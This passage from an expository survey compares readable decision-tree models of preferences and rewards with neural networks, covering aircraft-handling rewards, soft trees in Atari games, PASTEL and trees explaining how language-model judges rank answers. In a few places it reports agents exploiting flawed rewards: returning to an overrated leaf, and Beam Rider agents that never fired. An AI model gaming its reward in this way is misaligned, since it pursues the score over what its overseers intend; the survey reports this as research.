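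### Smooth and jagged preferences

*DT-PBO* provides the most direct comparison of trees and flexible models on pairwise choices. It ran the search for the best option 20 times on each of eight artificial preference functions, with the tree and with two kinds of Gaussian process.

They also measured how rugged each function was by taking three evenly spaced points on a line and recording how far the function's value at the middle point was from the average of its values at the other two.

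| Function | Average ruggedness | Tree compared with Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|
| De Jong | 1,162 | Better |
| Hölder | 703 | Better |
| Michalewicz | 489 | Similar |
| Levy | 259 | Similar |
| Schwefel | 231 | Better |
| Branin | 24 | Similar |
| Rosenbrock | 11 | Worse |
| Hartmann | 8 | Worse |

A Gaussian process assumes that similar options have similar scores. This lets it learn a lot about a smooth function from few answers, while a tree has to learn every step separately, but the assumption is misleading when the function is jagged. The tree did better on De Jong, Hölder and Schwefel, even against versions of the Gaussian process that assume less smoothness.

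As features were added, the tree fell behind the Gaussian processes on Rosenbrock and Levy, but the methods performed similarly on Schwefel and Michalewicz. When the researchers added random errors to the answers, the tree matched or outperformed the Gaussian processes on every function except Hartmann, as expected from the argument about noise.

In October 2026 Quadt and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, published a larger test of the same kind of tree. They used it to guide a search for designs that balance several objectives, such as a car's weight and its crash safety. The search used only 8 to 20 questions, depending on the number of objectives, and produced a set of candidate designs. The table shows how often the tree did significantly better than, about the same as, or significantly worse than a rival program that used a Gaussian process.

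| Objectives | Best design in the set | Average design in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 better, 20 level, 0 worse | 7 better, 14 level, 4 worse |
| 3 | 42 better, 28 level, 10 worse | 24 better, 24 level, 32 worse |
| 4 | 54 better, 18 level, 8 worse | 15 better, 21 level, 44 worse |
| 5 | 52 better, 18 level, 10 worse | 9 better, 16 level, 55 worse |

With more than two objectives, the tree's set of designs usually contained a better favourite than the other program's, but its designs were worse on average. Quadt and colleagues attribute both results to the tree narrowing the search less, which made it less likely to exclude the favourite and more likely to keep mediocre designs. The two programs also used different search procedures, so the results don't show that the tree modelled the preferences more accurately. An ordinary search that ignored preferences found a better favourite than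 either program did.

The same study compared the tree with one built on differences between features. On the best design, the tree did better than the difference-based tree in 238 of 265 cases and worse in four. The difference-based tree did worst with artificial decision-makers who strongly disliked anything below a threshold, which fits the objection that differences discard absolute levels. But it also used a less sophisticated method to choose its questions, which may explain some of its losses.

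### Sushi, surveys and patients' messages

All of those decision-makers were formulas, but *DT-PBO* also used real choices, including people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The researchers turned each ranking into pairs and held back 20% of the data for testing. They did the same with a few choices per person from two surveys, one about breast cancer screening and one about imaginary presidential candidates.

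| Data | Tree, training | Tree, new choices | Gaussian process, training | Gaussian process, new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Cancer screening | 99% | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Presidential candidates | 93% | 68% | 100% | 62% |

On the sushi data the tree lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Noise can't have masked a larger loss, because pairs that come from a single ranking never contradict each other. But the test may have been easy, because if the researchers held back pairs, as they did for the surveys, most of the answers follow from the training data, as with flats A, B and C in the section on depth. A program that ignored the features, chained the training choices together and guessed the rest would get about 86% right. To reach 99.8% on the training pairs, the tree must also have put nearly every sushi in its own leaf, which makes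 it closer to a ranked list than to a general rule about taste.

Two models can tie when neither predicts well. On the cancer screening survey, both were barely better than guessing. People may have answered inconsistently, or 16 choices each may have been too few to learn how they weighed ten attributes. Either problem would produce the same results, but asking more questions would fix only the second. The 63% given in the section on depth comes from a different test in the same paper, probably with different settings.

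On the test inbox of patients' messages, the tree was 69.9% accurate, compared with 65.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, the language model that supplied its features. The best earlier result was about 73%, about three points higher than the tree's. It came from a language model with extra training on the task, reported in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), which is also the source of the data.

Comparing the tree with Qwen alone favors the tree, because it had learned from experts' choices in the first inbox and Qwen had not. The differences are also uncertain because the test inbox has only 30 patients. Each patient appears in 29 of the 435 possible pairs, so badly misjudging one can lower accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the errors, since the benchmark kept only test pairs in which one patient was clearly more urgent. *DT-PBO* shows a pruned version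 of a larger tree, and the 69.9% may be the larger tree's accuracy.

Much of the readable tree's accuracy also depends on one feature, the language model's "actionability" score, which nobody can check by reading the tree. When the researchers removed this feature and grew a new tree, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 52.3% on the test inbox, but only from 83.9% to 83.8% on the training inbox. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate on the data they learned from but differ widely on new cases.

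### When a single tree loses heavily

The loss can be large, as an example from outside preference learning shows. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) predicts household income from an American survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A tree with four leaves, which used facts such as the spouse's education and self-reported social class, explained 28% of the variation in income on new data (an R² of 0.28). A boosted ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, explained 55%.

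R² isn't comparable with the accuracy figures above, but a rough conversion is possible. If predictions and incomes followed a joint normal distribution, the chance of correctly saying which of two households earns more would be

½ + arcsin(√R²) / π

This gives 68% for the tree and 77% for the ensemble. The true figures will differ, particularly for the tree, which has only four possible predictions, but a loss of around nine points is much larger than the loss on the sushi data.

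Part of the loss comes from using only four leaves. The rest may come from the difficulty of representing sums with a tree. Income plausibly depends on many features that each add a little, and a tree has to repeat the split for each feature in every branch. With ten yes-or-no features that each add a fixed amount, an exact tree may need 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, while a list of ten rules, each worth a set number of points, can represent the same sum.

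Liu and colleagues take advantage of this with a method that breaks the ensemble into its 32,000 rules, picks a few, shortens them and gives each a new weight. Ten rules reached an R² of 0.50, or about 75% on the rough conversion, which recovers most of what the single tree had lost. But the reader has to do some arithmetic, because several rules can apply to the same household and their effects must be added up, whereas in a tree each case ends in exactly one leaf.

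### Passing on the hard cases

Another compromise is to use readable trees for some cases and an unreadable model for the rest. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) describe trees in which a leaf can either make a prediction or defer the case to a second tree. Cases still deferred after the last tree go to the unreadable model, such as a boosted ensemble built with the program XGBoost.

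The program chooses each tree by trying to minimise

errors + η × deferred cases + τ × number of splits

where η and τ are the penalties for deferring a case and adding a split. Suppose 100 cases fall in a leaf. The leaf's own prediction would be wrong for 30 of them and the unreadable model would be wrong for 12. With η = 0.1, deferring costs 12 + 10 = 22, so the leaf defers. With η = 0.2 it costs 32, so the leaf makes the prediction itself. A leaf defers only when the unreadable model saves more than η errors per case.

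This calculation can go wrong if the unreadable model has overfitted. The model then looks best on the cases whose chance patterns it has memorised, so the tree sends it similar cases that it will get wrong in future. To reduce this risk, the program retrains the unreadable model at each stage, giving the most weight to the deferred cases but still using the others, especially those nearby.

Heile and colleagues let their trees defer at most 25% of cases to XGBoost. On the wine data, a single tree scored 83.4%, the defer trees 87.9%, and XGBoost 88.6%. On Rl, the dataset with the largest gap, the three scores were 76.1%, 79.7% and 82.8%. The method had to defer about 40% of cases to come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets.

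These tests used labelled cases. Deferral would cause more problems in a utility tree, which has to score both options to predict a choice. If it defers a quarter of all flats, about 44% of random pairs (1 − 0.75²) include at least one flat that the unreadable model has to score. The two models would also need to score flats on the same scale. A comparison tree avoids both problems because it treats the pair as one case. With either kind of tree, a reviewer can't see how the system handles the deferred cases, which may well be the ones that most need checking.

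### When to expect a small loss

Across the 17 labelled datasets for which Heile and colleagues list scores, one small tree trailed XGBoost by a median of 1.5 points. The tree was slightly ahead on a survey about ageing and more than five points behind on the wine data and Rl.

Developers can't tell from a tree's accuracy alone whether a more flexible model would predict better. On data about the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, the tree and XGBoost both scored 63%. On Rl the tree scored 76%, but XGBoost scored almost seven points higher. Developers therefore need to fit a flexible model to the same choices, even if they never intend to use it. If it does no better than the tree and both are close to the ceiling set by people's inconsistency, the tree loses little accuracy. If both are far below the ceiling, as they may have been on the cancer survey, the features or the data are inadequate,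 and the tie isn't evidence about how well trees work.

A readable tree is likely to lose little accuracy when a few meaningful features matter, when preferences change sharply at thresholds, or when people answer inconsistently, although inconsistent answers hide some of the loss. It is likely to lose a lot when people are consistent and weigh many features against each other smoothly. In that case, a weighted sum may predict better and be just as easy to read, so it is worth fitting one before giving up on a readable model.

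## Can a tree serve as the reward for training an agent?

Training an agent is a harder test for a preference tree than predicting choices. In a prediction test, the tree only has to rank the options it is given. An agent in training searches for whatever scores highest, which may be something the tree overrates. If a tree overrates 1% of all situations, only about 2% of random pairs include one of them, so the tree's accuracy barely drops. But an agent that learns to reach one of those situations may stay there for the whole task.

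An agent also has to find out which small changes are improvements, and the reward from a tree often doesn't show this. Suppose an aircraft has to approach another jet, and a tree gives a reward of 1 for every second within a distance of 50 and 0 for every second beyond it. The aircraft gets no extra reward for closing from 200 to 190, or for moving closer once it is at 49.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They treated one reward model as the truth and made a copy that ranked every pair of answers correctly but left only small gaps between the scores. A language model trained on this copy improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate rewards, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. The paper also proves a lower limit on training time, which rises by a factor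 of 10 if the variance of the scores among the model's likely answers falls by a factor of 1,000. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because continued training on an inaccurate reward can eventually make the model worse.

The experiments didn't include trees, but a tree can easily create the same problem. If everything an agent currently does falls in one leaf, it all gets the same score, so the variance is zero.

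Training also depends on the absolute level of the rewards. Adding the same amount to every leaf doesn't change a tree's predictions about flights of equal length, but it can change which behavior scores highest when flights differ in length. Suppose an aircraft can land after 15 seconds or circle until a 25-second limit. Circling scores higher if every second adds 1 point (25 versus 15), but landing scores higher if every second subtracts 1 point. In their aircraft study, Bewley and colleagues made all rewards negative in the landing task so that the aircraft couldn't gain reward by delaying.

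### Three flying tasks

The study used three simulated tasks. In Follow, an aircraft has to turn round and join a jet flying in a straight line. In Chase, the aircraft has to keep a jet in sight as the jet turns at random, without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway from a random position. Follow and Chase last about 20 seconds, and Land lasts at most 25.

A formula took the place of a human judge. For Follow, the reward at each moment was

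−(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × tilt error)

where closing speed is negative when the aircraft is getting nearer. For Chase, it was

−(|distance − 20| + 10 × sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The formula for Land had 15 terms, including penalties for climbing and for touching the ground before the runway. The program had to identify which of 30 available features mattered.

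After each new flight, the formula compared it with about five earlier ones, and the program updated the learned reward. This continued for 200 flights and 1,000 choices. The researchers ran the process ten times with trees and ten times with neural networks. The final trees had about 20 leaves, although the limit was 100.

A planning program chose the aircraft's controls. Every second, it used a model of how the aircraft moves to simulate 20 sequences of controls for the next ten seconds, and added up the rewards each would earn. It kept the best five, generated similar sequences and repeated this ten times before carrying out the first step of the plan. When all 20 sequences stay in one leaf of a reward tree, they earn the same total and the program has no basis for choosing between them. Planning required much less practice than learning by trial and error, which took about 50,000 flights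 to do as well on Follow.

To compare the rewards, the researchers scored each agent's flights with the true formula and calculated

regret ratio = (score with the true formula − score with the learned reward) / (score with the true formula − score of random flying)

Suppose an aircraft that plans with the true formula scores −500, one that plans with a tree scores −600, and random flying scores −1,500. The ratio is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, and lower is better. The table compares neural networks with trees that split on mistakes, the better of the two kinds of tree.

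| Task | Neural network, median | Tree, median | Neural network, best run | Tree, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | −0.010 | 0.057 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | −0.051 | −0.011 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | −0.030 | 0.011 |

With the typical tree as its reward, the aircraft performed worse than with the true formula, by 4% to 12% of the gap between random flying and flying with the true formula. With the typical neural network, the shortfall was almost zero. Negative values mean the learned reward worked better than the formula. This is possible because the planner looks only ten seconds ahead, and a learned reward may guide it better over that period.

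The gap between the medians was 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. The formula for Follow is a plain weighted sum, while the other two have more terms and sudden penalties, so trees may lose less when the true reward changes more abruptly. *DT-PBO* found a similar pattern when predicting choices. But the three tasks differ in too many ways to establish the cause, and Bewley and colleagues say the idea needs further tests.

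The numbers can also overstate a difference in flying. The researchers plotted 500 flights for the best reward of each kind. On Follow, the aircraft with the tree reward made a single banked turn and levelled out, and its flights looked almost identical to those with the neural network. Trees that split on variance did visibly worse, and with the best of them the aircraft sometimes never reached its position beside the jet.

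### Better predictions, worse flying

On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the recorded choices more accurately than the neural networks did, but the aircraft flew worse with the trees. The mismatch arises partly because the researchers measured accuracy on the choices that the models had learned from, and the program had grown each tree specifically to reduce mistakes on those choices. On a separate set of 200 flights for each task, the neural networks ranked the flights as well as the trees did, or slightly better.

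The other reason is that choices compare whole flights, while a planner needs a useful reward at every moment. The tree with one split at a distance of 50 can rank most flights correctly by counting the seconds spent within 50, because an aircraft that gets within 50 sooner usually has a lower average distance too. But an aircraft trained on that tree gets no extra reward for coming closer than 49, even if the true formula keeps rewarding it for approaching the other jet.

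The two measures also differ in the other direction in some of the soft-tree experiments below. A developer who wants a reward for training therefore has to test it by training an agent with it.

### Reading the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues analysed one tree in detail, the 17-leaf one from the best Chase run. This is the aircraft tree from the first section, which captured the altitude limit but not the ideal distance. Its regret ratio was still −0.011.

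The size of the penalties may help to explain this. The lowest distance in the tree's tests was 43.3. Under the true formula, an agent loses 23.3 points a second by staying there instead of at 20, but loses 100 by dropping below the altitude limit, so the tree's tests covered the more heavily penalized mistake. The researchers also used the true formula to pick this tree as the best of ten. They couldn't do that with trees learned from a pilot's choices, because there would be no formula to check against.

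The tree used all four features in the formula for Chase, but it also used some that are not in the formula, such as closing speed. The researchers see this as a sign of causal confusion, but suggest that it may have helped. An aircraft that is falling behind will be farther away in a few seconds, so penalising it early gives the planner a useful warning. A reader who spots an unexpected feature can't tell from the tree alone whether it will help or harm the agent.

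The tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true rewards across all recorded moments. Most leaves contained moments of similar value, but one high-scoring leaf also contained several whose true rewards were far lower. The researchers suggest splitting that leaf again, perhaps at the altitude limit. If they are right, the tree applies the limit in some situations but not others, which a reader who finds "altitude below 50" in one place could easily miss.

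In this same tree, one leaf had a high reward because of a single moment in a good flight. An agent could exploit such a leaf by returning to it repeatedly, but the low regret suggests that this one did little harm.

### From formulas to pilots

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) suggest in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* that fast-jet pilots might find it easier to compare two flights than to write down a rule for good handling, because they recognise it when they see it but can't always say what makes it good. Bewley and colleagues hope the resulting tree could score a trainee's flight and show when and why the score fell. Separate trees for several experts could show where the experts disagree.

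However, this study's results are the same as before, and all the choices still come from formulas. The researchers spent several hours designing those formulas and describe them as only some of many reasonable options. They leave choices by real pilots to future work. Bewley and Lecue had already used choices made by people, but only in simpler tasks. A pilot may care about something that none of the 30 features measures, or the tree may need far more than 20 leaves to represent the pilot's preferences.

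The researchers tested how well the method copes with less perfect judges. In one test, they made the formula choose wrongly some of the time, and in another, they made it give more weight to the end of each flight. Performance didn't fall much until about 20% of the choices were wrong, and a quarter of the data was enough to avoid a major drop. The gap between trees and neural networks generally narrowed as conditions got worse. These results are encouraging, but random errors are easier to average out than a pilot's consistent habits.

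### How a soft tree works

An ordinary tree's output has flat steps because each split sends a case entirely to one side. A soft tree sends it both ways, with a probability for each side. Kalra and Brown (2023) used soft trees as rewards in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* Their method also works on images, without anyone defining features by hand.

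At each split, the probability of going left is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of features, w holds a weight for each feature, b sets the position of the threshold, and β controls how sharp the split is. For example, a soft split at a distance of 50 might use p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(50 − distance)/20)). If the near leaf is worth 1 and the far leaf is worth 0, the rewards are as follows:

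| Distance | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.88 |

The soft reward keeps rising as the distance shrinks, but it is nearly flat at a distance of 200. A less sharp split would spread the slope over a longer distance.

In a deeper tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, if the first split gives a 0.7 chance of "near" and a second split on each side gives a 0.9 chance of "safe altitude", the probability of reaching the leaf for "near" and "safe altitude" is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

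| Leaf | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, safe | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Near, too low | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Far, safe | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Far, too low | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the last column gives a reward of 0.74.

To train the tree, the program adds up these rewards over each of two clips and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. If clip A totals 12 and clip B totals 11, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A small change in any weight, threshold or leaf value changes the loss slightly, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together. The method for ordinary reward trees first has to estimate a total for each clip and then divide it among the moments, but this method needs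 neither step.

Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. The first learns a probability for each reward in a list the developer provides, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The second learns a point between a minimum and a maximum reward that the developer sets. With a range of 0 to 3, a leaf that puts 70% of its weight on the maximum has a reward of 2.1.

### Averaging all the leaves or using one

Once the tree is trained, its reward can be either the average of all the leaves, as during training, or the value of the most probable leaf alone. In the example above, averaging gives 0.74 and the most probable leaf gives 1.0.

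The reward from the most likely leaf is much easier to explain than the average over all leaves, because a single description, such as "near and at a safe altitude", gives the whole reason for it. But the reward then becomes a series of flat steps again. The average changes smoothly, but every leaf contributes to it, so a reader of a tree with 16 leaves would have to consider all 15 splits at once.

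If a developer trains the agent on a soft tree's average across its leaves but shows reviewers only the likeliest leaf, the reviewers are checking a different reward from the one the agent pursues. The two rewards are nearly the same if the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, but then the tree has lost most of its smoothness.

### Grids of handwritten digits

Kalra and Brown first measured how much return agents lose when the tree uses only one leaf. They used grids where every square holds a picture of a handwritten digit, and an agent's true reward for visiting a square is its digit. The tree learns only from the pictures and choices between pairs of routes. The table shows the share of the best possible return that agents earned, averaged over 100 grids, using trees whose leaves learn a value between a minimum and a maximum.

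| Digits | Leaves | All leaves averaged | Likeliest leaf | Neural network | Random reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 99.98% | 100% | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 7.6% |
| 0 to 9 | 16 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 7.9% |

Averaging the leaves came within 1.5 percentage points of the neural network on the two larger tasks. Using only the most likely leaf lost no points with two digits, 2.8 points with four and 4.4 points with ten.

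On held-out pairs of routes with ten digits, the tree predicted choices with 90.8% accuracy when it averaged its leaves and 81.8% when it used one. The agents' return fell by only about half as many points, perhaps because a grid has several good routes and an agent can find one without ranking every pair correctly.

The type of leaf made a bigger difference than how the leaves were combined. Agents trained with leaves that chose from a list of rewards earned only 71.7% of the best return on four digits and 79.6% on ten. In the four-digit tree, every leaf's most probable reward was 0 or 3, so no leaf stood for a 1 or a 2.

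Each split in these trees is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels in the picture, so it can't be read like a test such as "distance below 50". To see what a split responds to, Kalra and Brown switched on one pixel at a time in a blank picture and recorded how the probability changed. In the four-digit tree, the resulting maps made sense. The first split separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. One of the next two used the vertical stroke of the 1, and the other used the point in the middle of the 3.

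The ten-digit tree was much harder to read. It had only 16 leaves, fewer than some of the aircraft trees, but its splits didn't use named features. The first split roughly separated upright digits from round ones, though 2, 3, 5 and 8 could go either way depending on the handwriting. Kalra and Brown could see some patterns further down but couldn't work out exactly how the tree sorted the digits. Its good results therefore don't show that a readable tree can do this task.

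### Two Atari games

Video games are a harder test, because the reward has to come from the screen alone. Kalra and Brown trained trees with three splits on existing comparisons of play in Breakout, where the player breaks a wall of bricks with a ball, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. Each split had its own small image-processing layer.

Some leaves in the first trees could not be reached. The Breakout tree used only two of its four leaves, so it could give only two different rewards when the reward came from the most likely leaf. The researchers therefore trained a second set of trees with a penalty that encouraged each split to send about half of the cases each way. The table shows game scores averaged over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few unusual runs.

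| Game | All leaves | Likeliest leaf | All leaves, balanced splits | Likeliest leaf, balanced splits | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

Every tree did worse than the neural network. Using the reward from the most likely leaf did worse than averaging the leaves in three of the four comparisons, and the best tree for each game used averaging. Kalra and Brown suspect that rewards from a single leaf change too rarely to guide the agent. But even the averaged trees were far behind the neural network, so that can't be the only problem. Four leaves may be too few for a video game. The results also varied widely between runs, and balanced splits helped in one game and hurt in the other.

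To read these trees, the researchers sorted game frames by how likely each split was to send them left, then looked at the frames at each end of the ordering. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks, and the researchers found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which earns the points. Missing bricks and points usually go together, since bricks disappear only when the ball hits them. But a player still receives a reward for missing bricks while doing nothing, and this reward could discourage an agent from clearing the wall if a new wall then appears.

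The Beam Rider tree contained a more serious mistake. One split gave a reward of 1 to frames where the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to frames where the player had just hit one. Hitting a ship produces a yellow flash, but so does losing a life, and the tree had apparently learned to treat the flash as a bad sign. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen, avoided being hit and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network's reward did the same in some runs, so the problem wasn't unique to the tree.

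Kalra and Brown report that they could see the problem in the trees before training any agent, which they couldn't do with the neural network. This is stronger evidence that rewards can be checked in advance than finding a fault after an agent has failed. But they had built the trees themselves, and they worked from a few extreme frames. The experiment doesn't show how often an outside reviewer would notice such a mistake, or how many mistakes appear only in ordinary frames.

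### Turning soft trees into ordinary ones

Since then, researchers have looked for ways to combine the easy training of soft trees with the short explanations of ordinary ones. Most of this work is on policies (the rules an agent uses to choose its actions) rather than rewards.

One approach is to train a soft tree and then harden it. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, a 2026 paper on planning bridge maintenance, calls this "freezing". Freezing makes the splits so sharp that nearly every case is almost certain to take one particular branch. At ordinary sharpness, a case with a weighted sum of 0.05, just past the threshold, has a 51% chance of going left. Making the split 100 times sharper raises this to 99.3%. The frozen tree behaves almost like the sharpened soft tree. But each split is still a weighted sum of many features, and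 the paper acknowledges that the added complexity makes the model harder to interpret.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) goes further and keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each split. This makes the tests readable but can change the tree's decisions. Suppose a split adds 0.6 × distance to 0.5 × speed, both measured relative to their averages, and sends positive totals left. A case with a distance of 0.5 and a speed of −1 has a total of −0.2 and goes right. With distance alone, the total is 0.3 and the case goes left. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (2025), by Milani, Zhang and colleagues, describes the performance loss from converting soft trees to standard ones as severe.

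*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids the conversion by using gradient descent to train trees with ordinary one-feature splits from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, shows how to use such trees in two standard methods for training agents. The same technique might be useful for reward trees, because it would remove the need to grow them in stages. But the reward would still be flat between thresholds, leaving the agent without guidance there. Abrupt changes are less of a problem in a policy, since an agent often has to choose between a few distinct actions anyway.

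Other researchers use named features without trees. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds a reward for language models from concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. Having people label examples of each concept is expensive, so the method selects the labels that are likely to be most informative. This reduced the number of labels needed to learn the concepts without making preference predictions less accurate. Such a reward can vary smoothly with each concept, but a reader still can't see how the model scores an answer's helpfulness.

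### Choosing between readable agents

If a readable reward is hard to train on, a developer can make the agent's policy readable instead. Milani and colleagues propose PASTEL, in which the policy is a tree that chooses actions, and people say which of two whole trees they prefer. The task already has a reward, so PASTEL uses these preferences to learn what else people want from the tree, such as fewer leaves or the use of a particular feature.

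PASTEL describes each tree by a few properties and assumes that a person's overall score for the tree is a weighted sum of those properties. The experiments used four: the reward the agent earns, the depth, the number of leaves, and whether the tree uses a certain feature or action. After each answer, PASTEL adjusts the weights as in a Bradley-Terry model.

The program first trains an agent that people can't interpret and fits a varied set of trees to its behaviour. It then removes every tree that another tree beats or equals on all properties. Suppose someone wants high reward and few leaves. They would prefer a tree with a reward of 480 and four leaves to one with 450 and nine leaves, so asking them about that pair would reveal nothing. Asking them to compare the first tree with one that has a reward of 500 and 12 leaves is useful, because the answer shows whether 20 more points of reward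 are worth eight more leaves to them.

PASTEL keeps several estimates of the weights and asks about the pair whose two possible answers would move those estimates in the most different directions. After each answer, it swaps branches between trees, changes splits at random, and rebuilds or removes branches to create new trees that should score well under the current estimates. The best of these trees become candidates for the next question.

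Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL with 35 simulated sets of preferences on two tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in PotholeWorld it changes lanes to avoid potholes. The program used 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld. The table shows how well the chosen tree matched the simulated preferences. A score of 1 is about the best match that a search with the true weights could find. The other rows show the results with parts of the method removed.

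| Version | CartPole | PotholeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| No new trees | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| All questions first, new trees afterwards | 0.986 | 0.716 |
| No removal of inferior trees | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Random questions | 0.988 | 0.971 |

Creating new trees helped on both tasks. In PotholeWorld the timing also mattered, because the first trees were poor and the program would have learned little about how people judge good trees if it had asked all its questions about those first ones. Choosing the questions carefully made almost no difference.

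A tree that represents an agent's policy shows what the agent will do, but not what it is trying to achieve. Kalra and Brown argue that this is a reason to make rewards readable too. A rule such as "change lanes if there is a pothole ahead" depends on the vehicle and the road. The reward behind it might be for avoiding damage without losing much time, and could still apply to a vehicle that needs different rules.

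The test conditions also favoured PASTEL. The simulated people scored trees by a weighted sum of the same four properties the program used, and their preferences never changed. A real person might reject a tree because one of its splits looks wrong, which none of those properties would capture. The researchers chose both tasks because a tree can represent the best policy, so the results don't show how much reward people would give up for a readable agent in a harder task.

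## Can a small tree explain how a language model judges answers?

A decision tree tests measurements, such as a flat's rent or a flight's altitude, but a chatbot's answer has no obvious ones. In January 2025 Min Li instead used ratings that people had given each answer, such as how correct or how wordy it was. Li fitted small trees to the choices of people and of language models to compare which qualities seemed to influence them. Li then built a reward model with a tree as its last step, which ranked first on RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models.

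The trees are easy to read, but it is harder to say what they reveal, partly because one of the five ratings is close to an overall verdict.

### Five ratings for every answer

The ratings come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues), a dataset made by the chip company Nvidia. About 1,000 American annotators rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three of them rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales. The researchers kept the three most similar sets of ratings for each answer and dropped answers on which people still disagreed strongly. In all, they and their contractor threw out about half of the annotations.

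| Rating | What it measures | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How helpful the answer is overall | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | Whether it has all the relevant facts and no errors | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | How clear and consistent it is | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | How much expertise it took to write | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | How much detail it gives, relative to the request | 0.55 | 0.06 |

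An agreement of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures were measured after filtering, so they overstate agreement in the raw data, which was 0.47 for helpfulness.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) later added direct human choices between the two answers to each prompt. Li used 2,448 of these pairs, each with ten ratings and a human choice.

### Thirty-four judges

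Li then showed the same pairs to 34 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and asked each model which answer was better. Language models often favour an answer because it comes first or second, so Li asked about every pair twice with the order swapped and kept only the choices that stayed the same.

This check removed a lot of data. Even the most consistent model repeated its choice on fewer than 80% of pairs. Some inconsistency is reasonable because the models couldn't declare a tie, but 13 of the 34 were consistent on less than half of the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. Five were consistent on less than 10%, so they nearly always chose the same position regardless of the answers' content. Li dropped every model below 20%.

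For a model just above that cutoff, only about 490 of its 2,448 choices remain, all cases where the content of the answers outweighed their position. The trees therefore describe each judge on a different set of pairs that excludes the doubtful ones.

For each remaining judge, Li grew a comparison tree on the differences between the two answers' ratings. The program chose splits by log-loss, which is low when a leaf's predicted probabilities fit the choices in it. If the first answer wins 100 of 200 pairs, the loss before any split is 200 × ln 2 = 138.6. A split on helpfulness might produce two groups of 100 in which the first answer wins 80 and 20 times, lowering the loss to 100.1. A split on verbosity that produces two groups of 100 with 55 and 45 wins lowers it only to 137.6, so the program splits on helpfulness.

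Li limited all the trees to depth 3 after finding on separate data that this worked well for people and for most of the models. The tree for human choices split first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence. GPT-4o's tree had the same order with slightly different thresholds. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity and split on correctness only further down.

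A single tree's first split can be due to chance, so Li also refitted each judge's tree 100 times on reshuffled data and averaged how much each rating contributed. In these averages too, the models that most often agreed with people relied mainly on helpfulness and then on correctness, while those that agreed least, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, relied heavily on verbosity.

### A feature that restates the verdict

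The human tree and GPT-4o's tree both split first on how helpful each answer is overall, which is nearly the same as asking which answer is better. The match is therefore only weak evidence for what Li takes it to suggest, that humans and GPT-4o make decisions in a similar way. Similarly, the tenant's tree would explain little if its first split were on which flat the tenant had given the higher overall mark.

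We can measure the overlap in *HelpSteer2-Preference* because its annotators rated both answers and then chose between them in the same sitting. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness. When they strongly preferred one answer, the helpfulness ratings were 3 or 4 points apart in 93.4% of cases.

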